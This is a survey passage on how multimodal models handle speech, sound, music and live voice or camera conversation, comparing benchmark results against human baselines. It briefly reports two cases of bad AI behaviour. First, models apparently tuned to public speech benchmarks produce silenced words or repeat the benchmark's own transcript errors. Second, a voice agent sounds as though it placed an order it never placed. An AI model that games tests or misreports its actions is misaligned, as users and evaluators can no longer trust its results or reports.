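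Multiple-choice questions can also let a model answer correctly about a sound that its transcript leaves out. In one video, a boy whistles to a pet. The model chose the whistle without hearing it, because the other three options were things he might have said and the transcript contained no words at that moment. In another, the model identified an unseen helicopter because the speaker mentioned it. An open question such as "what can you hear?" would give the model fewer clues.

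**Tone.** In SleuthVLM, the model is told that the transcript leaves out tone of voice, but none of the published score breakdowns separates out questions about tone. In one successful run, the model inferred that a song was angry from lyrics such as "We want you gone", even though the choir was smiling. The same method would fail on the annoyed "oh, great" in the kitchen clip. The best evidence on tone is still Billa's sarcasm test, in which a native model scored eight points higher than the strongest cascade.

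**Fast motion** is a weaker argument for native input. At one frame per second, a native model will usually miss the glass hitting the floor too, whereas SleuthVLM can sample those seconds at 8 fps. But SleuthVLM has to find those seconds first, and the transcript helps little if nobody speaks when the glass breaks. The sound of the crash would be a much better clue for a model that processes audio. Even with extra frames, a model may still misinterpret the motion, as the tests of counting and direction showed.

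Agents still need models that can see and hear, but they have moved some of that work into separate tools. When Yang and colleagues put GLM-5.2, a text-only model, in charge of their system, it scored 65.4 percent on Minerva, about as well as leading native models, although a vision model inspected every frame for it. The evidence so far supports only the claim that the model in charge does not need to hear to answer most questions about recorded speech.

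Developers may not have to choose between native models and agents that use tools. In *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the Qwen Team describes a native model trained to search and use tools. It scored 63.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 62.5 percent for its closest text-and-image relative, so learning to process sound did not noticeably weaken its coding. On LVOmniBench, its score rose from 63.3 percent in a single pass to 73.6 percent as an agent, about two points below Opus 5.5 with a transcript.

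## Hearing, and combining sound with pictures

SleuthVLM could answer most questions about recorded speech from a transcript, largely because software now turns clear speech into text with very few mistakes. Models are less reliable with the rest of a soundtrack, such as tone of voice, background noise and music. When a video's sound and pictures disagree, even leading models often report a sound that matches the pictures instead of the one in the recording.

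### How word error rate works

Speech recognisers used to have separate parts for matching audio to speech sounds, speech sounds to letters, and letters to likely words. Most current ones are single networks that learn from huge collections of recordings and transcripts. The standard measure of their accuracy is the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words) and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose that the person in the kitchen clip says, "Oh, great, that was my last clean glass," and the recogniser makes three mistakes:

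| Spoken | oh | great | – | that | was | my | last | clean | glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | oh | great | well | that | was | my | – | clean | class |

It inserted "well", deleted "last" and substituted "class" for "glass". Three mistakes in eight spoken words give an error rate of 37.5 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a system adds enough words.

The measure treats all words alike, although "class" ruins the sentence and "well" barely matters. It also usually ignores formatting. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that removes punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um" before comparing a transcript with the correct text.

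A low word error rate doesn't guarantee a usable transcript. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 workplace recordings containing details that must be exact for software to use them, such as file paths, commands and identification codes. The best system got every detail of this kind right in only 68.7 percent of the recordings. Systems with lower word error rates were only slightly more likely to get these details right.

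### Clear speech and difficult speech

The best systems make almost no mistakes when transcribing clear recordings of people reading aloud. On the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard test made up of audiobook recordings, Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives an error rate 0.16 points, or 11.9 percent, below the strongest competitor's. Those figures imply an error rate of about 1.2 percent for Alibaba's system.

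Everyday speech is harder to transcribe because people hesitate, interrupt one another and leave sentences unfinished. The ranking by Srivastav and colleagues averages error rates across audiobooks, meetings, talks, company calls and parliamentary speeches. In March 2026 the best average was 5.4 percent, or 7.3 percent on a separate set of longer recordings. By November the best average for short recordings was about 4.4 percent, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), with roughly 2 percent for read speech and 5 to 12 percent for spontaneous speech. The best systems of 2005 had error rates of 20 to 30 percent, though on different recordings.

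Some of the recent scores are probably too high. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voice systems, includes several checks for whether developers have tuned models to public benchmarks. In one, the researchers silenced names and numbers in the recordings, and some models wrote the missing words anyway. In another, models reproduced mistakes from the benchmark's transcripts instead of the words in the recording. They mostly stopped doing this when a generic synthetic voice read the same text. Most of the 11 models tested showed signs of tuning on at least one check, although the mildest sign was only a preference for the benchmark's spelling conventions.

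**Noise.** A second voice seems to cause more trouble than steady noise. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) tested a Chinese voice-command system near an air conditioner. The system got fewer than 3 percent of characters wrong at most fan speeds and 5.1 percent at the highest. When someone else was talking, the error rate rose to between 6 and 11 percent. Unlike a fan, a second person makes the same speech sounds as the first, so the system has to work out whose words to write down.

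Noise also causes mistakes that are hard to spot in a transcript. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that helps people remember things, tested its recogniser on LibriSpeech recordings with added noise. The recogniser got 9.3 percent of words wrong when the speech was ten times as powerful as the noise, and 10.6 percent when it was about three times as powerful. Nearly all the mistakes were substitutions, so a reader would see a wrong word instead of a gap.

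Two transcription systems can have the same average error rate and fail in very different ways. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, found that Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe both had error rates just over 7 percent on quiet English dictation. On whispered English, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7 percent and OpenAI's to 8.8 percent. Zoom's system left out more than a quarter of the whispered words. These figures come from one speaker, but in a check with 107 speakers, four systems lost 7 to 31 percent of whispered words and six lost less than 2 percent.

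**Accents and languages.** *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that two older models, Whisper Large and Conformer Large, had error rates of 2 to 3 percent on LibriSpeech and about 38 percent on English with a Nepali accent. Differences in the recordings may explain part of that gap. In *CARB* (2026), which compares speakers within one dataset, error rates were roughly twice as high for people with heavy accents as for native speakers.

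*CARB* also gave the models context for each answer. This reduced errors overall but made the models more likely to write the expected answer when the speaker had said something else. In a language lesson, that would hide the learner's mistake. The cause is the language prior, which helps with unclear words but leads to errors when the speaker says something unusual.

Accuracy also varies greatly between languages. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 averaged a 2.7 percent error rate across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese in the ranking by Srivastav and colleagues. On public Arabic tests, its error rate was 24.5 percent, according to *Sada-ASR* (2026), and other leading systems had rates of about 23 to 40 percent. The European recordings are all of people reading aloud, and testers may have treated Arabic punctuation differently, so language doesn't explain the whole difference.

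### Tone and emotion

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* also tests whether voice systems use tone, for example when someone says "yes" but sounds afraid or reluctant. The researchers gave 15 systems either a recording or only its transcript, and people rated how well each reply suited the speaker's feelings.

The recording did not reliably help. In nine natural scenarios, four systems did better with the recording, ten did worse and one did the same. In ten scripted scenarios, ten systems did better and five did worse. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points on a five-point scale in both sets, while three Gemini models gained almost nothing in either. With so few scenarios, much of this could be chance. Five of the 15 systems were cascades, which mostly can't use tone. But if the other ten had used tone well, the recording should have helped more consistently.

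The researchers found a similar weakness when they asked models to judge the expressiveness of synthetic voices. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, averaged 0.47. It fell to 0.25 without the easier tests, in which the text or an instruction made the intended emotion clear. The models agreed especially poorly with people about whether a voice still belonged to the same speaker after it began to whisper, shout or sound furious.

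These results are consistent with Billa's sarcasm test, in which a native model beat the best cascade. A native model can get some information from tone, but today's models use tone much less reliably than words.

### Where people still do better at listening

In *RAIL*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 models with people on 32 sound-only tasks in five groups: auditory processing, reasoning, memory, knowledge and efficiency. Six models scored higher than people overall, but none did in auditory processing, which includes separating overlapping speech sounds, following a rhythm, locating a sound and understanding distorted speech.

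The overall result is a weaker measure of listening than it seems, because some tasks also test memory or knowledge. In one memory task, the listener hears a long conversation in which speakers add, remove and swap items on a list, and must then give the final list. In a knowledge task, the listener must work out what a machine does from its noise. A language model has obvious advantages in both once it has recognised the sounds. On average, the models scored 56 percent on knowledge and 44 percent on auditory processing. The human figures are fairly rough because they come from 24 people and a sample of 640 questions, each answered by only two to five people.

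### Background sounds and music

Many tests of everyday sound and music have no human score in developers' tables. One of the broadest is *MMAU-Pro* (2025), which has 5,305 questions covering 49 skills. *WeMM-Video* lists results for seven models, the best of which scored 70.9 percent on MMAU-Pro. The best score was 70.0 percent on HumMusQA, a set of questions about music, and 46.6 on MusTBench, another music test. The same seven models got only 1.2 to 2.3 percent of words wrong on clean LibriSpeech recordings, but transcription is a different task from answering questions, so these figures don't measure how far music lags behind speech.

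A better comparison comes from the NJU-LINK Team (2026), in *OmniVideoBench*, who sorted 1,000 questions about videos by the kind of sound involved:

| Model | Speech (762 questions) | Other sounds (147) | Music (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.7 | 57.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.1 | 55.2 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.7 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 39.3 | 34.7 | 37.4 |

All four models did best on speech. Gemini's music score rose by 14 points from one generation to the next, but its score on other sounds did not improve. Each music score is based on only 91 questions and is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the size of that rise is doubtful. The music questions may also be harder than the others. To measure human performance, the team gave the questions that needed musical knowledge to two experts, so the human baseline does not represent ordinary listeners.

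Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on LVOmniBench showed that newer models can answer many questions about music and other sounds when they also have a transcript and search tools, but less reliably than they can transcribe speech.

### Why speech is ahead

Models have much better training material for speech than for other sounds. Audiobooks come with their text, and films and broadcasts often have subtitles, which provide a nearly exact transcript of what is said. Nobody writes a comparable record of the sounds in a kitchen, noting the hum of the fridge, the radio next door and the moment a glass hits the floor.

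Even when datasets describe other sounds, most of those sounds come from things visible in the video. In *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) sampled several collections of captioned videos. In VAST-27M, which has 27 million videos, they counted an average of 1.1 sounds with a visible source per video and 0.3 without one. A model trained on such data can often predict the right description from the pictures, so training does little to teach it to use the sound.

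Yan and colleagues built a collection of 10,000 videos, with an average of 3.9 sounds from visible sources and 2.3 from sources outside the picture. These sounds were hard to label. The team used two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 2, and compared the results with human labels for 300 samples. The two models agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each had an F1 score of about 0.46, a measure that falls when a model misses real sounds or reports false ones. Combining the two, adding information from the pictures and having Gemini 2.5 Flash check the result raised the score to 0.89. Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 2 are older models, and newer ones may need less correction.

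The language model also helps more with speech than with other sounds. If a recogniser can't distinguish "glass" from "class", the preceding words "my last clean" make "glass" much more likely. A crash could be a plate, a vase or a window breaking, and with no surrounding words to narrow it down, the model has to identify it from the sound itself or from the picture.

### What combining requires

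A model that can recognise every sound and object separately may still misinterpret a video. In the kitchen clip, it has to match each sound to its source, so that it attributes "oh, great" to the person and not the radio. It has to synchronise the sound with the pictures to tell whether the remark came before or after the crash. It also has to detect when the two conflict, for example because someone has replaced the soundtrack.

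Models do fairly well at matching speech to people. *WeMM-Video* reports 75.9 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 72.6 percent for its own largest model on AV-SpeakerBench, a test about the speakers in videos. Clear speech from a visible person is probably the easiest case, because the pictures, the voice and often the conversation point to the same speaker.

Researchers disagree about whether perception or reasoning is the bigger problem. In a trial with only six people, *AVI-Bench* (2026) found the largest gap between people and models on its most basic tasks, which it calls sensation. On one of them, people scored 90.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.5 percent. But *UNO-Bench* (2025) found the same model about as good as human experts at perception and worse than them at reasoning. People scored only 74.3 percent on its perception questions, partly because they missed details and knew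 fewer facts than the model. These results suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose, and that a model can be good at recognising things but very bad at certain simple comparisons.

### Sound inferred from the pictures

In ordinary videos, a falling glass nearly always makes a crash, so a model can describe the crash correctly without using the soundtrack, and an ordinary test would mark it right. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models were using the soundtrack by changing the sound and leaving the pictures alone. It used videos of accidents, such as people slipping, crashing on skis or breaking things, because these create strong expectations about the sound.

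They altered the soundtracks in three ways:

- **Shift:** they moved the sound earlier or later, so that the crash came before or after the impact.
- **Mute:** they replaced the sound with silence.
- **Swap:** they used the sound from another video.

They also tested the original clips, because otherwise a model that called every soundtrack faulty would get a perfect score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the six models.

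| Model | In sync, original | Shifted | Sound present, original | Muted | Sound matches, original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 46.5 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 | 1.4 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 |

Gemini correctly said that every original clip had sound, but it recognised silence in only 13.4 percent of the muted clips, so it did only slightly better than a model that always answered "there is sound". Five of the six models described sounds that matched the pictures in more than 80 percent of the muted clips. Wen and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

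The results on timing were more mixed. Qwen3-Omni answered "in sync" almost every time, which explains why it scored 100 percent on the originals and 1.4 percent on the shifted clips. Gemini gave the correct direction of the shift in 46.5 percent of the shifted clips and the wrong direction in roughly another 20 percent, which means it reported a problem in about two thirds of them. It also reported a problem in 45 percent of the clips that were in sync, so it was sensitive to timing but not reliable. It did better when the shift was larger, which is consistent with using the sound at least a little.

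Wen and colleagues give no human score for these clips, but nearly everyone would notice that a video was silent. Selvakumar and colleagues had already found the same behavior in a small model from 2025, and these results show it in one of Google's strongest models of early 2026. Newer models, including Gemini 4, may do better. GPT-5.5 is missing from the comparison because the version the researchers used could not accept a video's sound directly.

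### Whether training reduces the error

Wen and colleagues then tried to correct the habit in Qwen3-Omni. They first trained it on example answers that compared the sound with the pictures. Next, they used preference training with pairs of answers about altered clips, in which the better answer checked the soundtrack and the worse one described what the pictures suggested. They mixed in ordinary video examples so that the model would keep its other skills. The final preference stage used about 10,000 examples.

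| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation, the team's own clips | 34.3 | 83.1 |
| Synchronisation, VGGSoundSync | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Video-MME | 69.2 | 70.1 |
| LVBench | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| WorldSense | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Daily-Omni | 68.2 | 67.9 |

The score on the team's own clips rose by almost 49 points, from 34.3 percent. A model could get about that starting score by always answering "in sync" if the clips were evenly split among early, late and in sync. On VGGSoundSync, which uses videos from another collection, the gain was about 20 points, so only some of the skill carried over to new material.

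Scores on the ordinary tests barely changed. This means the correction did not damage the model, but it also shows how little those tests depend on checking the soundtrack. A model can go from almost never noticing a shift to usually noticing one without improving on WorldSense or Daily-Omni, both of which use video with sound.

Training the model to detect shifted sound did not enable it to detect missing or swapped sound, so Wen and colleagues had to add a small number of examples of each. The model's average score across all three kinds of alteration was then 28 points higher than the original model's. Such a large gain from so little training suggests that the model had lacked relevant training more than ability, much as light training had improved answers about motion. But because training on shifted sound did not carry over to the other alterations, developers may have to find and correct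 such failures one at a time.

### Human baselines on video with sound

*OmniVideoBench* tests models on questions that need both the sound and the pictures. Its 628 videos come from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili and last from a few seconds to about half an hour. One question requires a model to work out from the conversation which player made a certain move in a game, and then to say where a poster hangs relative to that player. The team removed questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from sound or pictures alone and questions that a text model could answer without either.

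People scored 82.7 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the NJU-LINK Team's results, scored 61.8. The ten people tested, eight of them graduate students with experience in this kind of research, had no time limit. Without the soundtrack, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 41.5 to 31.3 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Transcripts recovered part of the loss on questions about speech but helped very little with music and other sounds.

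The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.1 percent as an agent, which, taken at face value, closes about 40 percent of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and people. However, the same model's score can differ between papers by almost as much as that improvement. The NJU-LINK Team reports 55.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash on this test, while *WeMM-Video* reports 63.3 percent.

*MMOU* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with 20,000 ten-choice questions about 11,877 videos. In one question, the model must count the shadows on a skating rink at the moment a horn sounds. On the main set of 15,000 questions, people scored 84.3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.2 percent. The models were less accurate when the evidence came late in a long video, and counting was among their weakest skills.

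Models can answer more of the questions from the wording alone than the test's design would suggest. Qwen3-235B, a text model, scored 37.5 percent when given only the questions and options, where guessing would score 10 percent. That is about half as far above chance as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the full video and its sound. When the researchers also gave Qwen3-235B written descriptions of the pictures and sound, its score fell to 33.1 percent. They take this as evidence that captions are no substitute for processing video and audio together, but the model did better without captions, which suggests that the captions also misled or distracted it.

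### Did a model overtake people on MMOU within months?

In November 2026, *WeMM-Video* listed Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7 percent on MMOU. Next to the 84.3 percent that people had scored in the original paper, this looks as if a model had closed a 20-point gap in a few months. The two figures are not comparable, because they come from different questions. The 84.7 percent is for "test-mini", a separate set of 5,000 questions, and Goel and colleagues report other scores for it:

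| | Main set, 15,000 questions | Test-mini, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Goel and colleagues | 64.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, Goel and colleagues | 46.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, *WeMM-Video* | – | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, *WeMM-Video* | – | 84.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.4 points higher on test-mini than on the main set. The change of questions therefore explains about 70 percent of the apparent 20.5-point rise from 64.2 to 84.7 percent. On test-mini, the gap between people and the best model was initially only four points.

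It's unclear why test-mini is so much easier for Gemini and slightly harder for people. Its videos average about 12.6 minutes instead of 8.7, which might explain the lower human score. Its correct answers average 70 words instead of 26. Longer answers give a model more details to check against the video, and perhaps more clues in the wording, but a person has to read ten of them for every question.

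The proper human score for comparison is 82.6 percent, 2.1 points below Gemini 3 Flash. Even that lead is doubtful, because Qwen3-Omni-30B, which appears in both papers, scores 6.4 points higher on test-mini in *WeMM-Video* than in *MMOU*. *WeMM-Video* combined official results with its own tests, while *MMOU* asked each question with the options in five different orders and used the most common answer. If the difference in method helped Gemini as much as it helped Qwen, Gemini 3 Flash would have scored about 78 percent under *MMOU*'s method, no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

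The human score is also uncertain because it is the average of five graduate students, who could pause and rewind but could not return to an earlier question. The evidence suggests that Gemini 3 Flash performs at about the level of these students on test-mini, but does not show that it has overtaken people. The evidence includes no score for Gemini 3 Flash on the main set, where the known gap was five times as large.

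## Live conversation by voice and camera

Most of the tests described so far give a model a complete recording and plenty of time. In a live conversation, the input is still arriving when the model has to respond, a delay of a second feels slow, and sometimes the best response is to stay quiet. Voice models have improved quickly at all of this since 2024, and on simple reasoning questions the best now score higher in speech than GPT-4o did in text. Live video has progressed less, and OpenAI's newest voice system launched without it in July 2026.

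### Where the time goes

Linguists who timed conversations in ten languages found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds between one speaker and the next. Planning even a short reply takes longer than that, so people must start planning while the other person is still talking.

A cascade runs its steps one after another. The table compares a plausible time budget for one exchange through a cascade with that of a speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces sound directly. The cascade's figures are illustrative. The speech-to-speech column uses the 0.44-second processing time that the Qwen Team calculated for the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni.

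| Step | Cascade | Speech-to-speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for enough silence to conclude that the speaker has finished | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Finish the transcript | 0.2 s | – |
| Generate the first few words | 0.4 s | 0.44 s, including the first sound |
| Synthesise the first sound | 0.2 s | – |
| Send data over the network, both ways | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 1.4 s | about 1.0 s |

This cascade starts speaking as soon as it has a few words. Waiting for a complete 80-token answer, generated at 40 tokens per second, would add about two seconds. ChatGPT's original voice mode took at least 2.8 seconds on average to respond.

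Real services can be much slower than such calculations suggest. The *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus as taking 2.64 seconds to produce its first sound in December 2026, six times the Qwen Team's figure. The team's calculation covers the model's processing, but users also wait for the network and for other people's requests.

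### Knowing when to speak

A speech-to-speech model saves time in the middle of the exchange, but half of the remaining delay in the table comes from waiting for silence. Until recently, a small separate model called a turn detector detected when the user had finished, and the main model could start only after that. Uberti and Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, explain that the detector cuts people off if it triggers too early and makes every reply sluggish if it triggers too late.

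Suppose the person in the kitchen says "oh, great", pauses for 0.8 seconds, and adds "that was my last clean glass". A detector that waits for 0.5 seconds of silence will interrupt. Raising the limit to one second avoids that, but adds half a second to every reply. Background noise can also cause detection errors.

Full-duplex models don't need a detector, because they keep listening while they speak. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), GPT-Live chooses many times per second whether to talk, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can also produce backchannels, the short sounds such as "mhmm" that show a listener is following.

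Full Duplex Bench tests how models handle pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels. On the subset that Artificial Analysis uses, scores for Google's live models rose from 30.3 percent for a September 2025 preview to 94.5 percent for Gemini 4 Live.

The benefit of full duplex itself is less clear. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 beat the earlier GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 points on Full Duplex Bench. On Artificial Analysis's smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-Live-1 scored 94.9 or 97.3 percent, depending on the model behind it, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 95.7 percent at high reasoning effort. The smaller version may leave out the situations where full duplex helps most. The language-learning company Speak, an early customer, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 percent less often than turn-based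 systems had.

### Two designs for a speaking model

Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, was an early full-duplex model. It treats a conversation as two streams of sound that never stop, one for the user and one for itself. Time advances in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step, an audio encoder turns the user's latest sound into eight codes, and the model predicts eight codes for its own next sound, which a decoder turns back into a sound wave. It also predicts a piece of text, a written version of what it is about to say, which helps keep its sentences coherent. If w is this text, a the model's own sound and u the user's sound, each step draws from

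p(wₜ, aₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, u₁ … uₜ₋₁)

When Moshi isn't speaking, it produces codes for silence. Interruptions need no special handling because they are periods when both streams contain speech. The delay before it replies can be as short as 0.2 seconds, about the same as between people.

But Moshi has very little time to reason. A minute of speech is only about 200 text tokens, so 500 tokens of reasoning would take two and a half minutes to say aloud. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Moshi scored 61.0 percent on turn-taking and 4.4 percent on spoken reasoning questions. PersonaPlex, which Nvidia built on Moshi and released in January 2026, scored 91.0 percent on turn-taking but only 19.1 percent on reasoning.

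Alibaba's Qwen Omni models have a Thinker, which writes the reply, and a Talker, which speaks it. Alibaba trains the two as one system. The Talker starts turning the first words into sound codes as soon as they are ready, while the Thinker continues writing. A decoder turns the codes into sound in short pieces, and the app plays each piece as it arrives.

This resembles the last two stages of a cascade, but the Thinker receives the user's voice directly. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker also receives the Thinker's internal vectors, which can carry information about tone that the written words lack. Because the Thinker still produces text, it can use reasoning skills learned from text. Dividing the model this way doesn't determine when it should speak, so that requires a turn detector or extra training.

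### Do models reason worse aloud?

In *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), Artificial Analysis tested this by turning 1,000 written reasoning questions into speech with 23 synthetic voices. The questions involve logical arguments, directions, counting objects and working out who is lying. One question is whether someone who turns right, takes 10 steps, turns around and takes 10 more ends up back at the start.

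| How GPT-4o received the question and answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Text in, text out | 92 |
| Text in, speech out | 74 |
| Speech in, speech out | 66 |

The gap is larger than it looks because three quarters of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would score roughly 38 percent. GPT-4o scored 54 points above that in writing and 28 points above it aloud, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

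Most of the loss came from speaking the answer rather than hearing the question, though the comparison isn't exact because the speech scores came from different versions of GPT-4o. A system that chained a speech recogniser, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser lost very little, so the spoken questions were not too hard to understand. A likely reason for the loss is that a model can work through many steps when it writes an answer, while spoken answers are usually short.

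By December 2026, many voice models had passed GPT-4o's written score. The next table gives Artificial Analysis's results for recent models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The customer-service test, τ-Voice, uses a simulated caller and covers tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies.

| Model | Spoken reasoning | Turn-taking | Customer-service tasks | Seconds to first sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
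| Gemini 4 Live (high effort) | 98.3 | 94.5 | 75.0 | 0.39 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra (medium effort) | 90.1 | 94.9 | 74.5 | 1.34 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (high effort) | 96.6 | 95.3 | 39.8 | 1.14 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2 | 98.4 | 54.6 | 1.54 |

The gap has nearly disappeared on these questions. But they are easy by current standards, and the best models score 99 percent on them, so the results can't show whether a gap remains on harder problems.

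GPQA, the set of hard science questions, leaves more room for improvement. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2 percent at launch, compared with 45.3 for Advanced Voice Mode, the system it replaced. The best written score in Kimi's table from the same month was 94.1. The 84.2 and 94.1 come from different testers and perhaps different underlying models, so the ten-point difference is only a rough guide to the remaining gap between spoken and written answers.

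Progress on customer-service tasks has been faster still. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that no voice model had passed 53 percent. In December, the highest-scoring model, Phonic 1.1, reached 82.8. The test had been renamed τ-Voice 2.0 by then, but GPT-Realtime-2 scored 39.8 both times, which suggests the scores are comparable. GPT-Live-1 had a small advantage in this test because it received extra instructions for handing over work.

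### Thinking without falling silent

Reasoning takes time because the model has to write it out, even if nobody sees it. At 100 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cause ten seconds of silence before the first word. Developers can therefore set how much a model reasons. In the next table, each cell gives accuracy on the spoken reasoning questions and the time to the first sound, both from the December leaderboard.

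| Model | Minimal effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3%, 0.96 s | 96.6%, 2.99 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 62.7%, 0.85 s | 74.7%, 4.28 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8%, 1.12 s | 96.6%, 1.14 s |

GPT-Realtime-2 seems to avoid the conflict, but in June Artificial Analysis had measured 2.33 seconds to its first sound at high effort. Since then, either OpenAI has made it faster or the measurement has changed. The time to first sound also doesn't show when the answer arrives, because a model can start with "let me think about that" and give the useful part several seconds later.

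GPT-Live handles the problem the same way. Its voice model keeps the conversation going while a separate model reasons or searches the web. The voice model then works the result into what it is saying. To shorten the wait, the system starts the reasoning model when the call begins and has it process the conversation so far, before anyone has asked a hard question (Uberti and Malkani). Since September, OpenAI has let ChatGPT Voice use its GPT-6 models for this work (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*).

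With this design, voice users benefit whenever OpenAI improves its text models, but the speaker's tone can be lost, as in the cascade. GPT-6 Astra does not accept audio, so when GPT-Live passes it a question, the tone is lost unless GPT-Live describes it in words. GPT-Live also has to identify which questions are too hard for it, which might explain why GPT-Live-1 with Astra scores lower on the simple reasoning questions than several models that do their own reasoning.

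### What listeners prefer

In the Speech Agent Arena, paid participants talk to two unnamed systems about the same task, such as ordering a takeaway, and choose the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports that faster systems generally did better. The favourite in August was Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal effort, but it completed only 74.6 percent of tasks that required an action. In some conversations, the system sounded as though it had placed the order when it had not. A cascade from ElevenLabs completed 90.5 percent.

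Speed explains only part of people's preferences. On the December leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at high effort has a rating of 1,063 with a delay of almost three seconds, while Gemini 4 Live has a rating of 949 with a delay of 0.39 seconds. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would choose the slower system about two times in three. The delays were measured on reasoning questions and may be different in everyday conversation, which requires less reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also has one of the lowest turn-taking scores among current commercial models. In the conversations it reviewed, Artificial Analysis found that popular systems tended to sound more natural and produce fewer odd noises, which neither the delay nor the turn-taking score measures.

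### Remembering a live camera feed

With a recording, a model can go back and look again. With a live camera, it can only use what it has kept. Meng and colleagues describe memory as a state that the system updates at every moment:

mₜ = F(mₜ₋₁, zₜ, q)

Here mₜ is the memory at time t, zₜ is what the model has just seen and heard, and q is the question. In live use, the question often comes after the evidence. If someone asks "where did I put my keys?", the answer depends on whether the system kept a detail that seemed unimportant ten minutes earlier.

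A model's simplest form of memory is its context window, but video fills it quickly. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* gives an input limit of 128,000 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Live. At the rates in Google's guide for recorded video, a window of that size would hold about 22 minutes of low-resolution video with sound, 7 minutes at high resolution, or over an hour of sound alone.

After that, the system has to discard or compress something. Streaming DVC, a 2024 captioning system in Meng and colleagues' survey, groups what it has seen into a fixed number of clusters, so its memory stays the same size however long the video runs. GPT-Live shortens the earlier part of a long conversation. The model must then reprocess everything it has kept, which takes time. To avoid a pause, OpenAI prepares a second copy of the model with the shortened conversation while the first keeps talking, then switches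 to the second. A similar method could work for video, but any summary loses details, possibly including the keys.

### Speaking up unprompted

Someone might also point a camera at the kitchen and say, "Tell me if anything breaks." The model must then keep deciding whether to speak, and silence is nearly always right. If it decides once per second, it makes 3,600 decisions an hour. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 36 unwanted alerts in that hour, when perhaps only one glass breaks. A model that is right 99 percent of the time could therefore be too annoying to use. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the real warning.

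Streaming benchmarks test these abilities by showing the model only the video that precedes a question, or by checking whether it responds at the right time. *WeMM-Video* includes several related tests of interaction through video and sound. In one, based on Qualcomm's Interactive Video Dataset, people ask aloud about what their camera is showing.

| Test | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | WeMM-Video-35B-A3B, direct answer | WeMM-Video-35B-A3B, with reasoning |
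|---|---|---|---|---|
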